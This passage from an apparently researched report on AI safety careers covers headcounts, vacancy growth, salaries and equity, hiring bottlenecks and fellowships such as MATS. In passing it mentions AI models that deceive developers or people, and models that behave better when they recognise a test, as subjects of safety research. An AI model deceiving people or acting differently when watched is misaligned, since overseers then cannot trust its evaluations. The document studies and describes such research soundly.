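Staying also makes more sense if safety staff can change decisions, though most have little formal power over releases. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that test results can matter. But Anthropic released the more usable version of Claude Mythos 5 and later regretted it. Former employees disagree about how much pressure there is. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safety team in February 2026, wrote that the team constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). Robinson described a similar problem at OpenAI, but Coxon had seen no such compromise at Anthropic.

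If Marks is right that senior people worry most, company leaders already believe the danger is real and keep developing AI because of their rivals. Convincing them is therefore not the main task for safety staff. An employee can do little about competition between companies from inside one of them, which is the best argument for Benton's choice to work on outside checks.

The July letter was an attempt to influence all the companies at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and it was probably more influential because the signatories still worked at the companies. But they were asking the government to act, so endorsing the letter required little of the companies. The White House accord that followed in September has no mechanism for slowing development.

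A company can slow down on its own to some extent. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks and followed a public failure, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay because its safety staff asked for one.

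Publicity is another kind of influence, and people who leave a company and people who stay can help each other use it. Coxon could speak freely because he had resigned. Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for the company, then made his warning harder to dismiss by confirming parts of it.

### Does safety work help a company go faster?

Safety work does more harm than good only if it adds more risk by speeding up dangerous development than it removes. RLHF shows that safety research can speed up development a lot, but it may be unusual. Few other alignment methods have done as much to make a product worth buying, and Christiano argued that safety research normally contributes only a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up development.

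Safety work can also speed up a company's releases without making its models more capable. The engineers who built GPT-6 Astra's safeguards made its release possible if OpenAI would otherwise have held the model back. If OpenAI would have released it anyway, they only made the release safer. OpenAI's framework suggests that the company would have waited, although the framework's exception for rivals' releases leaves some doubt.

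The balance between reducing risk and speeding up development varies from job to job. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably improves the product directly, and one who builds filters may help it reach the market. An engineer who tests whether a model deceives its developers does less to speed up development, because the test adds little to what the model can do and a bad enough result can stop a launch.

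## How large is the job market, how fast has it grown and what does it pay?

By the most detailed public count, about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, roughly twice as many as three years earlier. The true number is probably higher, because the count undercounts staff at the largest AI companies and misses many university researchers. It also leaves out safety engineers who work on cars, aircraft, medical devices and bank models. Frontier AI companies advertise alignment jobs at roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a year before shares and bonuses.

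### How many people work on AI safety?

Official employment statistics have no category for AI safety, so the available figures come from people who compiled their own lists. The early figures were rough. Vox reported in 2020 that about 50 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, counted about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 in total. That same year, 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people in total were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

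Stephen McAleese made a more systematic count in 2022 and estimated that about 300 people did technical AI safety work and about 100 did non-technical work such as policy research. McAleese listed the organisations that worked on AI safety, estimated how many full-time researchers each one had, and added a figure for people who worked independently. If an organisation had no web page naming its researchers, McAleese asked people who worked there, looked at publication records, or used LinkedIn's estimates of staff numbers. The count covered only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so it excluded engineers who tested driverless cars or looked for bias in lending models.

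McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025, using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then checking their websites to estimate how many staff each had. The technical list has 70 entries with an estimated 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. Excluding three organisations that had closed, the total is 620.

Of the 70 organisations listed, 55 have ten people or fewer, and many are a single professor's research group. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff. Anthropic has 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and Goodfire, an interpretability company, 29.

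A second list covers policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 FTEs at 45 organisations. The European AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, has 50 of them, and the think tank GovAI has 40. Few of these people are engineers. Some of the institutes also study much more than AI safety. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has 25 FTEs on the list, but one of its members thought that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

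The two lists total about 1,100 people, the figure that often matters to funders. The technical list is the better guide to the number of engineers, although it also includes research scientists, doctoral students and people who run training programmes.

### How far off could the count be?

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told McAleese that the list measured how many people worked at AI safety organisations. Many academics do technical safety research full-time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The list counted 10 full-time equivalents at the researcher's centre, but the researcher estimated that it had about 18. McAleese accepted that the count was a stand-in for the size of the field.

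Coverage of China is also incomplete. The technical list has one Chinese entry, a group of ten at Peking University, but the Berkeley researcher knew of Chinese institutes that call their work AI safety and were not on the list. A list compiled mainly from English-language websites would tend to miss them.

The low figures for the frontier companies surprised several readers. McAleese's list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI's Superalignment team alone had about 20 people in 2023, according to Jan Leike, who led it. McAleese estimated the companies' numbers partly from their published research agendas and counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The count therefore excludes people who spend part of their time on safety, and probably most of the engineers who build filters and monitors for deployed models, since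 they seldom publish research.

Some errors inflate the total. The list includes Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research events, twice, once with 10 full-time equivalents and once with 40. It also includes 20 people at MATS, which mainly trains newcomers.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 85 FTEs between them, about a seventh of the list's total of 620. Doubling their figures would raise the total by 14%, to 705. Correcting these three companies alone would double the total only if they actually had 705 FTEs between them.

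In 2026, about 373 people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

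| Version of the technical count | FTEs |
|---|---|
| As McAleese published it | 620 |
| Without the larger entry for Apart Research | 580 |
| Without the smaller entry for Apart Research | 610 |
| With the three largest companies' staff doubled | 705 |
| With 370 staff at those three companies | 905 |

The last row is a rough upper estimate of these companies' effect on the total. Mentat points out that the column does not define a safety role, and alignment research, red-teaming, policy and user moderation are different jobs. If half of Olson's 373 work in policy or moderation, the technical total falls to about 720. Olson also counted six months later, when the companies had had time to hire.

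The 3.4% is harder to interpret than the headcount because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who do not make models more capable. Safety staff must therefore be a larger share of technical staff, but nobody can say how much larger without a breakdown by role. A company can also raise its percentage without adding safety staff, by employing fewer salespeople.

McAleese's figures look more reliable for small organisations. McAleese put METR at 31 FTEs in September 2025, and it had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. A small non-profit can list all its staff on one web page, but a company with thousands of employees rarely discloses who works on what.

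A reasonable estimate is that between 600 and 1,000 people worked on technical AI safety in late 2025 at organisations that a careful outsider could identify. Even more people could have been doing similar work elsewhere in universities and industry. In a public tracker of AI safety papers, a known safety organisation or funder was involved in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026. Many of the other authors may have written one safety paper and returned to different work, so the papers can't be used to count jobs. But they suggest that lists of safety organisations cover a shrinking share of the research.

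These figures are small compared with the wider AI labour market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million US advertisements for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026, an average of about 100,000 a year. It included only jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems.

### How fast has the field grown?

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year. At that rate, the field doubles in

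ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years.

The two headcounts imply faster growth. Going from 300 to 620 in three years requires an annual rate of

(620 / 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 27%,

which means doubling in about 2.9 years.

The rates differ partly because they cover different periods. Growth was slow from 2010 to 2020 and much faster afterwards, so a curve fitted to all 15 years gives a lower rate than the last three years alone. But some of the apparent growth since 2022 comes from better searching. McAleese's 2022 data had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 data had more than 100 for the same year. One reader pointed out that this happens when each new search finds people who were already in the field. If staff numbers grew by 21% a year to reach 620 in 2025, there would have been about 350 staff in 2022 instead of 300.

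The fitted curve has its own weakness. For the 2022 version, McAleese took each organisation's current size and founding year and assumed that it had grown in a straight line from zero. The 2025 list gives the same two facts for each organisation, so its history probably rests on a similar assumption. Under that assumption, Anthropic, founded in 2021 and listed with 40 safety staff in 2025, would have had 10 in 2022 and 20 in 2023, regardless of how many it actually had. The 21% therefore depends much more on when organisations were founded than on when they hired.

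New organisations seem to account for most of the increase. Those founded in 2023 or later have about 240 of the 620 FTEs, including all 50 at the AI Security Institute. If the 2022 figure was right, the older organisations grew only from 300 to about 380. Job seekers may find that a new organisation with five staff has no training programme, no spare managers and money for only a year or two.

The 2022 curve predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, which was 22% too low. Forecasts from the new curve could be wrong by as much in either direction. If growth continued at 21% after September 2025, a count by the same method in December 2026 would give about 790 people, or about 840 at 27%. Another reader thought the most recent points seemed to show growth starting to level off. McAleese replied that the data stopped in September, so organisations founded later in the year were missing.

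Non-technical work appears to have grown faster, from about 100 people to 489, but these figures are less reliable. In 2022 a critic argued that the true number was nearer 55, because the list counted everyone at institutes where only a few people worked on AI safety. A straight line also fits the non-technical numbers since 2010 well, so they do not clearly show the accelerating growth seen in technical work.

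### Vacancies nearly doubled in a year

Job advertisements are more up to date than headcounts. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, said at the company's Talent Connect conference that vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91% in 12 months, according to the Ukrainian news report *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (InternetUA, 1 October 2026).

The increase did not come from a general hiring boom. US job openings fell to 7.08 million in August, the lowest in five months, and monthly hires were close to a ten-year low, excluding the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, Fortune). The increase also seems to exceed the growth in AI jobs generally. LinkedIn announced in August 2026 that US advertisements for AI jobs had roughly doubled since 2023, which is about 26% a year if spread evenly over three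 years.

Other AI specialisms grew faster. InternetUA reports a rise of 169% for AI forensic analysts, who investigate what an AI system did, and 226% for experts who install AI in customers' businesses. Large percentages are common for new job titles because the starting numbers are small. InternetUA gives only the percentage, so a rise of 91% could mean going from 100 vacancies to 191 or from 10,000 to 19,100.

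The bigger problem is that LinkedIn's AI safety category includes analysts and policy specialists as well as technical researchers and engineers. The examples in InternetUA's report include an analyst at Anthropic who enforces child safety rules, a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google, and a programme manager at Meta who works on compliance. These jobs can prevent serious harm, but few of them involve building or testing a model.

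Even a technical title can cover a wide range of work. OpenAI's advertisement for *Data Scientist, Safety* covers jobs in several teams, which work on problems including misalignment, fraud, abuse and the protection of vulnerable users. The same advertisement could therefore suit a data scientist who detects stolen payment cards or one who measures how often a model deceives people.

A broad category can grow quickly even if one part of it grows slowly. Suppose there were 1,000 AI safety vacancies last year, 200 for engineers and 800 for policy staff and analysts. If engineering vacancies rose by 20% to 240 and the others rose by 109% to 1,670, the total would rise by 91% to 1,910. The total would also rise by 91% if every kind of vacancy grew at that rate, so LinkedIn's percentage doesn't show how fast engineering vacancies grew.

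The choice of search terms affects the number of jobs counted as much as the growth rate. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) studied the related field of privacy jobs in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era*. They collected 2,254 US advertisements from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025, using job titles that privacy specialists hold. They kept only the 1,143, about half, that had a suitable title and a complete description mentioning actual privacy duties. Some of the rejected advertisements mentioned privacy only in standard wording, such as an equal opportunities statement.

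Their results also show that few of a field's job advertisements may be for engineers. The most common title was privacy counsel, with 59 advertisements, while privacy engineer had 28. More than half of the advertisements mentioned AI, often because the employer had added responsibility for AI to an existing job. Employers probably add AI safety to existing jobs too, as they did with AI ethics in the jobs that Ladders counted.

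### Why a vacancy is not a job

Yener and colleagues treat job advertisements as signs of what employers want, because they over-represent highly skilled work and do not show whom an employer hired. An employer may withdraw an advertisement, fill the post internally, or leave it open for a year because no applicant is good enough.

One advertisement can also stand for several jobs. METR's March 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* replaced separate ones for research engineers, machine-learning engineers and research leads, and covered vacancies in three research areas. Counting advertisements would have suggested that METR's demand for staff fell when it merged them, although METR wanted to grow.

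Duplicate advertisements inflate the count of jobs. Anthropic's advertisement for alignment scientists and engineers, for example, has appeared on the company's website and on a job board run by the venture capital firm Accel. A program that collects advertisements from many sites has to recognise such copies, which is difficult when one site shortens the text or changes the title.

Even a perfect count of vacancies would grow at a different rate from employment. Vacancies measure hiring, which includes replacing people who leave, while employment is the number of people in post. Suppose a field has 1,000 staff, of whom 10% leave each year, and it grows by 20%. It advertises 300 jobs, 100 to replace leavers and 200 to expand. The next year it starts with 1,200 staff and has to replace 120. If vacancies rise by 91% to 573, and employers fill them all, the field gains 453 people. Employment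 then grows by 38%, which is faster than the previous year's 20% but much less than the 91% rise in vacancies.

If employers fill only half of those 573 vacancies, employment grows by 14%, which is slower than the year before. Vacancies can rise because employers are hiring faster or because they are finding it harder to hire. Several AI safety employers say they cannot find enough suitable people, so part of the 91% rise may come from jobs that stayed open.

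LinkedIn members' profiles measure hiring more directly than job advertisements do. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's study of women in AI used profiles to find out who had started new jobs, and advertisements only for pay. The study found that women made up 26% of people hired into US AI jobs in 2025, compared with half in other occupations. CSET likewise estimated demand from advertisements and the size of the workforce from a separate set of employee profiles. People choose their own job titles and may update their profiles late, but the same approach would show how many people had started AI safety jobs, which the 91% does not.

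### What the jobs pay

The clearest evidence on pay comes from employers' job advertisements. Many salary figures are public because California requires employers with at least 15 staff to state a salary range in each advertisement.

| Job | Date | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher or engineer, OpenAI | November 2026 | $295,000–500,000 |
| Alignment researcher or engineer, Anthropic | January 2026 | $315,000–340,000 |
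| The same job at Anthropic | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Researcher, METR | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| Data scientist for safety, OpenAI | October 2026 | up to $325,000 |
| Analyst for policy and child safety, Anthropic | October 2026 | up to $285,000 |
| Child and family safety strategist, Google | October 2026 | up to $239,000 |
| Programme manager for compliance, Meta | October 2026 | up to $209,000 |

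The four figures from October come from InternetUA, which stresses that they are the most each employer offers for a particular job, not average pay for safety staff. Pay figures also depend on which jobs are counted. The maximum for an alignment engineer at OpenAI is more than twice that for the programme manager at Meta, and LinkedIn's broad category could include both.

Between Anthropic's two advertisements for the same job, the minimum pay rose by 11% and the maximum by 47%. The gap between minimum and maximum also widened from $25,000 to $150,000, which suggests that the later advertisement covers more levels of seniority. The rise in the minimum is therefore probably closer to the change in pay for an engineer with a given amount of experience, but two advertisements are too few to be sure.

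An advertised range does not show where in the range people usually start. The midpoint of OpenAI's range is $397,500, but if most recruits are fairly junior, the typical salary could be nearer $330,000. OpenAI says the amount depends on experience, skills and the local job market. The job can be based in San Francisco or London, but the advertisement gives a single range in dollars, so someone hired in London cannot easily tell what to expect.

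Some employers also pay more than they advertise. METR says it would consider paying "much higher" than its range for very experienced and exceptional researchers. By August 2026 its highest advertised salary was $503,000, according to 金融界. The maximum in its March notice was $450,000, though the later figure may be for a more senior post.

METR pays unusually well for a non-profit. Its engineers can earn base salaries similar to those at the frontier companies, its main competitors for staff. Smaller non-profits and university groups generally cannot match this, and doctoral students who do safety research earn a small fraction of it.

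Governments pay much less. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The top of that range is below METR's minimum. The institute can offer other benefits, for example early access to unreleased models and influence on government policy. It has 50 technical staff, so some engineers apparently accept the lower pay.

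### Shares and bonuses

Base salary may be less than half of what an engineer at a frontier company earns. OpenAI's job advertisement offers "generous equity" in addition to the salary, with a bonus for some employees. Anthropic's also offers equity. Neither advertisement gives an amount, and California's rule on salary ranges does not require one.

Shares usually vest over several years, meaning the employee gradually comes to own them. Suppose an engineer has a base salary of $400,000 and receives shares worth $1.2 million that vest in equal parts over four years. If the shares' value stays the same, the engineer earns $700,000 a year. If it halves, the total is $550,000, and if it doubles, $1 million. Two engineers with the same job and salary could therefore earn very different amounts if one joined before a rise in the company's value and the other after it.

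An engineer who leaves before any shares vest, as Coxon did at Anthropic, gets none. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell until it goes public or arranges a sale, so their value on paper is not the same as income.

A non-profit such as METR has no shares to give, so if METR and OpenAI both offer base pay of $450,000, the OpenAI offer may be worth far more. Readers can easily miss this difference in news reports that present METR's salaries as equal to those of the companies it evaluates.

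### Does safety work pay more than other AI work?

Alignment jobs pay far more than the average AI job. A typical US advertisement for an AI job lists about $177,000, according to LinkedIn, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. OpenAI's minimum pay for an alignment researcher is two thirds higher than the typical AI job's. But most of that gap probably comes from the employer and the location. Frontier companies hire highly experienced people in one of the world's most expensive cities, while LinkedIn's figure includes ordinary companies across the country.

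Comparing teams at the same company is fairer. Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security* averaged the salaries in OpenAI's 451 open job advertisements and found that the company offered higher salaries in its security and safety systems teams. Thinknum sells this kind of data to investors, who want to find signs of a company's strategy.

The averages do not show that an engineer would earn more by moving from capability work to safety. Sales and marketing are among OpenAI's largest areas of hiring, and those jobs pay less than senior engineering. Safety teams may also advertise for more senior people than other technical teams do. Measuring a premium for safety would require comparing total pay, including shares, for jobs with the same seniority, location and technical requirements.

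The difference in pay is probably small. Safety and capability engineers need much the same skills, so many safety engineers could move to a better-paid team or a competitor if their company paid them much less. Some people would accept lower pay to work on a problem they consider urgent, which could lower safety salaries a little, but METR's advertisements suggest that even an employer with a strong mission has to pay close to the market rate for experienced researchers.

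## What do employers look for, and why is hiring hard on both sides?

METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still cannot find enough staff, while capable people apply for AI safety jobs for months without success. Both can happen because employers mainly lack people who can work independently and supervise others, and many applicants would need supervision themselves.

### The skills employers name

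Most technical safety jobs call for strong Python, the language machine-learning researchers use most. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), ARENA, a four-to-five-week course for engineers moving into alignment, expects applicants to already know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability.

Frontier companies expect much more. Their engineers share a codebase so large that many developers would struggle in it, and one careless change can break experiments that many colleagues are running. When yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed employers for the training programme MATS in early 2024, they found that virtually every job at these companies required excellent software skills.

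Engineers also have to judge how long their code needs to last. A script for one afternoon's experiment can be untidy, but a tool that 50 colleagues will use for two years needs tests and documentation. MATS Research lists this judgement among the skills that applicants often lack, along with learning an unfamiliar system quickly and coordinating with other teams. A 2024 job advertisement from METR also asked for engineers who could tell where it was safe to cut corners.

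Running experiments on language models requires some knowledge of statistics. Suppose a change in training appears to reduce a model's rate of bad behaviour from 10% to 8%, with 200 attempts on each version. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. An engineer would need about 1,600 attempts on each version to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. Someone who doesn't make this calculation may persuade the team to adopt a change that does nothing.

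Engineers then have to explain the result to people who were not involved. In early 2026, METR asked for researchers who could pick out the right information for managers and warn of risks early.

Employers find "research taste" the hardest skill to define. It means choosing problems worth solving and good ways to attack them. Suppose a team suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and an engineer has two weeks to investigate. Running the existing test another 10,000 times would give a more precise score but not answer the question. Building a realistic simulated company might answer it but would take three months. The engineer could instead remove the details that make the existing test look artificial and compare the model's behaviour on the two versions. That would take a few days, and a clear difference would mean the team should not trust its earlier scores. An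 engineer with good taste thinks of this option early and abandons it if the first results are too confusing to interpret.

How much each skill counts depends on the job. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the formula that the programme used for applicants to its experimental research track in summer 2026:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

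Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Mentors then made their own choices. Those working on interpretability gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on oversight and control preferred software engineering and soft skills, according to a separate analysis by MATS (2026).

### When a doctorate matters

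A doctorate matters most for people who want to lead research. Most research leads have one, and universities usually require one for permanent research posts. It matters much less for engineers. Most of the fellowships that Larkin lists do not require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. When MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2024, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate, though some of those without a doctorate may have been studying for one.

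Employers care more about the several years of supervised research and the published papers that a doctorate usually provides than about the degree itself. MATS advises applicants that they can gain research experience through a master's or doctorate with a strong supervisor, a part-time research programme or independent projects. Its 2026 analysis found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across several rounds of selection. An engineer without a doctorate can therefore compete, but usually needs other evidence of having finished a piece of research.

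### What employers told MATS

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from two sets of interviews by MATS. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with people including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. For the late 2025 study, John Teichman alone conducted and analysed all 23 interviews.

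Both studies report the interviewers' impressions, and neither gives a full count of who said what. The 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously. MATS chose the employers for the later study using its own knowledge of the field, and only a few worked on governance. MATS also depends on donors who want more people in AI safety, so it benefits from findings that employers need more recruits and that fellowships help supply them. But it also has a strong reason to understand what employers want, because it needs them to hire its fellows.

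The 2024 study divided workers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Connectors combine theory with experimental evidence to devise new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or explaining the work. On a project to find hidden flaws in models, a Connector might propose planting known flaws to compare detection tools. An Iterator would train the models and run the comparisons, while an Amplifier would keep the team organised and make sure other groups could use the results.

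These types describe strengths rather than job titles, and experienced people often fit more than one. yams and colleagues named Ethan Perez of Anthropic as the leading example of an Iterator, and Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as Connectors.

| Employer or funder in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
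| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at frontier companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them, so they wanted experienced Iterators. Small organisations usually began with one Connector's idea and wanted staff to carry it out. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". As organisations approached about 20 staff, their founders could no longer manage everyone, and the need for Amplifiers grew.

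A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the ranking did not fit their team, which considered managers its most important hires. They added that the team could not have completed a recent major paper without research engineers. The reply was that each manager makes it possible to hire 5 to 10 more Iterators, so the field needs fewer managers even though each one makes a large difference. A common request in the interviews was for 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

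Another reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone with a good new idea might start an organisation, and a survey of current employers can't measure the value of that. The low demand for Connectors therefore shows that they had trouble finding jobs, but not that the field had enough good ideas.

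By late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators most, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. In 2024, MATS had examined the common claim that a lack of research leaders was holding the field back and found it only partly true, mainly at medium-sized organisations. Its later study describes a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers as a major constraint on technical organisations generally. The shortage may have grown as more newcomers arrived, but MATS did not interview a fixed group of employers, so some of the change could come from who was interviewed. MATS did not formally check how well its 2024 findings had held up.

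The 2025 interviews also showed that frontier companies fill many production safety jobs with their existing engineers, who already know their employer's systems. Outsiders cannot easily learn these systems because the code is private, and the work usually requires years of software engineering experience. A research fellowship is therefore poor preparation for these jobs, although companies may consider fellows for safety research if they have special knowledge, such as how to evaluate language models. Companies also advertise production jobs publicly, so outsiders have a chance, but they may be competing with the hiring manager's colleagues.

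### Why a shortage leaves good applicants without jobs

A senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers well. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors and each can train three people at a time. The field has room for 300 newcomers, whether 1,000 people apply or 10,000. If a tenth of those newcomers become supervisors in the next year, the field will have room for 390. More applicants would let employers choose better people, some of whom might learn to supervise sooner, but most of the extra applicants still wouldn't get a place.

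Because supervision is scarce, a bad hire costs an organisation more than a salary. Suppose a good recruit adds eight months of useful work in the first year, while a bad one uses up 12 months of colleagues' time. Hiring is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%:

8p − 12(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.6.

An employer who gives an unknown applicant a 50% chance would expect to lose two months by hiring them, and would do better to leave the post empty. If the employer gives another applicant an 80% chance because a trusted colleague has worked with them, the expected gain is four months. The unknown applicant may be just as good, but the employer has no easy way to find out.

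Employers rely heavily on references from people they know. The people MATS interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a trusted researcher, than to qualifications, interviews or even publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS's own selection offers some evidence of this preference. In summer 2026, mentors listed 19.6% of applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation for an offer or the waiting list, compared with 7.2% of other applicants, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The gap overstates the effect of the reference, because people who have worked at such an organisation also tend to have more relevant experience. Mentors still left out four fifths of the applicants who had such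 a reference.

Applicants without such contacts need a job or fellowship to earn the reference that would help them get one. A few large organisations have enough supervisors to take on more staff, but their internal rules limit how many people they may hire.

Large numbers of applications make employers even more cautious. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects role, which would take about 56 hours to review at five minutes each. Applicants can also use AI to write a CV that matches the advertisement exactly, and one recruiter met candidates who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. Written applications have become weaker evidence as a result, so a recommendation from a colleague is more attractive.

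Applying can be slow and discouraging, according to interviews in 2026 with 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field. They had 15 years' experience on average, in areas such as technology, law, government and operations. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven of the 18 at some point felt they could not keep trying. Candidates at every stage were often rejected with little or no explanation, so they could not tell whether they lacked a skill or had described it badly.

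The interviewers also spoke to seven people who ran organisations or worked on recruitment. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in each round who seemed ready to advance. That employer had more able applicants than vacancies. But others found that some candidates with impressive CVs did poorly when they tried the work, so there are probably fewer qualified people than applications suggest.

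These interviews are better evidence about managers, policy specialists and operations staff than about engineers. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on hiring problems, and people who find a job easily are less likely to respond. The interviews show that experienced people can spend months trying to enter the field, but not how often this happens.

### METR's missing staff

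METR, with about 35 staff, is the clearest example of an employer affected by the shortage. According to 金融界, its founder, Beth Barnes, says METR would ideally be many times larger and can raise the money it needs, but cannot find the people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, says the shortage limits how many questions the team can study, particularly about how models reason internally, and would like the whole field to have ten times as many people.

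In September 2026, METR advertised pay of up to $578,583 for a cyberforensics specialist, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026). But it cannot match the equity that frontier companies offer. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more of those companies' staff might join METR if governments set clear rules for outside evaluation. METR's shortage of staff is therefore partly due to what it can offer, although Barnes is probably right that more donations alone would not solve it.

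Higher pay could also move the shortage elsewhere. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR, for example, left Anthropic's safety team with one fewer experienced researcher. The field gains staff only when employers recruit from outside it or train newcomers, and training requires managers. If one manager can supervise 5 to 10 people, as the reply to the interpretability team's objection assumes, METR would need roughly four to seven more managers to double in size.

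Proposed laws could make the competition for staff worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits of large AI companies and independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. Illinois passed a lighter auditing law in July 2026. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. Auditors would have to hire many of these people from the companies and evaluators that already compete for them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs auditing standards, called regular audits "a really intensive ask" but thought the field could meet the demand with a concerted effort.

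### Fellowships

Fellowships are meant to relieve this shortage by giving newcomers supervised experience and letting senior researchers see their work before anyone offers them a permanent job. In MATS, the largest technical fellowship, fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, often from a frontier company or a safety non-profit. MATS says fellows in the winter 2027 round will receive $19,200, free housing and $24,000 of computing.

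Other programmes suit people at different stages. LASR Labs in London runs 13-week team projects and pays £15,000. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and does not require experience in AI safety. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that these research programmes expect. It covers participants' costs and publishes its whole course online.

Competition for places is strong. This is what happened to applicants for MATS's summer 2026 round, using the figures in *B1*:

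| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Mentors invited to a test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
| Mentors ranked | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and scored the applications that passed it. This saved mentors from reading more than a thousand applications, but most applicants never had their work reviewed by the person they hoped to work with. The scoring also favoured experience close to the mentor's subject, multiplying the research score by 0.6 for applicants whose experience was distant. Someone with equal marks for research, technical and soft skills would therefore lose a fifth of their total score for coming from a distant field.

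A rejection from MATS is weak evidence that someone lacks ability. Earlier, when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

Other programmes are also selective. Larkin cites a May 2026 LessWrong post estimating that full-time programmes accept about 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones accept closer to 20%. According to the same post, the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would mean little more than 30 places. People may apply to several programmes, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than these rates suggest.

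The good results that programmes publish are self-reported. MATS says that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an announcement for its autumn 2026 round, it gave 80% for those who finished before 2025 and reported 527 alumni in total (MATS). The two percentages cover different groups, so they do not show that placement got worse.

If the 75% figure held for all 527 alumni, about 395 of them would work in the field, equal to nearly two thirds of the 620 technical staff in Stephen McAleese's 2025 count. That share is surprisingly large, but some alumni work on policy or in organisations McAleese missed, and MATS may also define the field more broadly. The 75% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many fellows get permanent engineering jobs.

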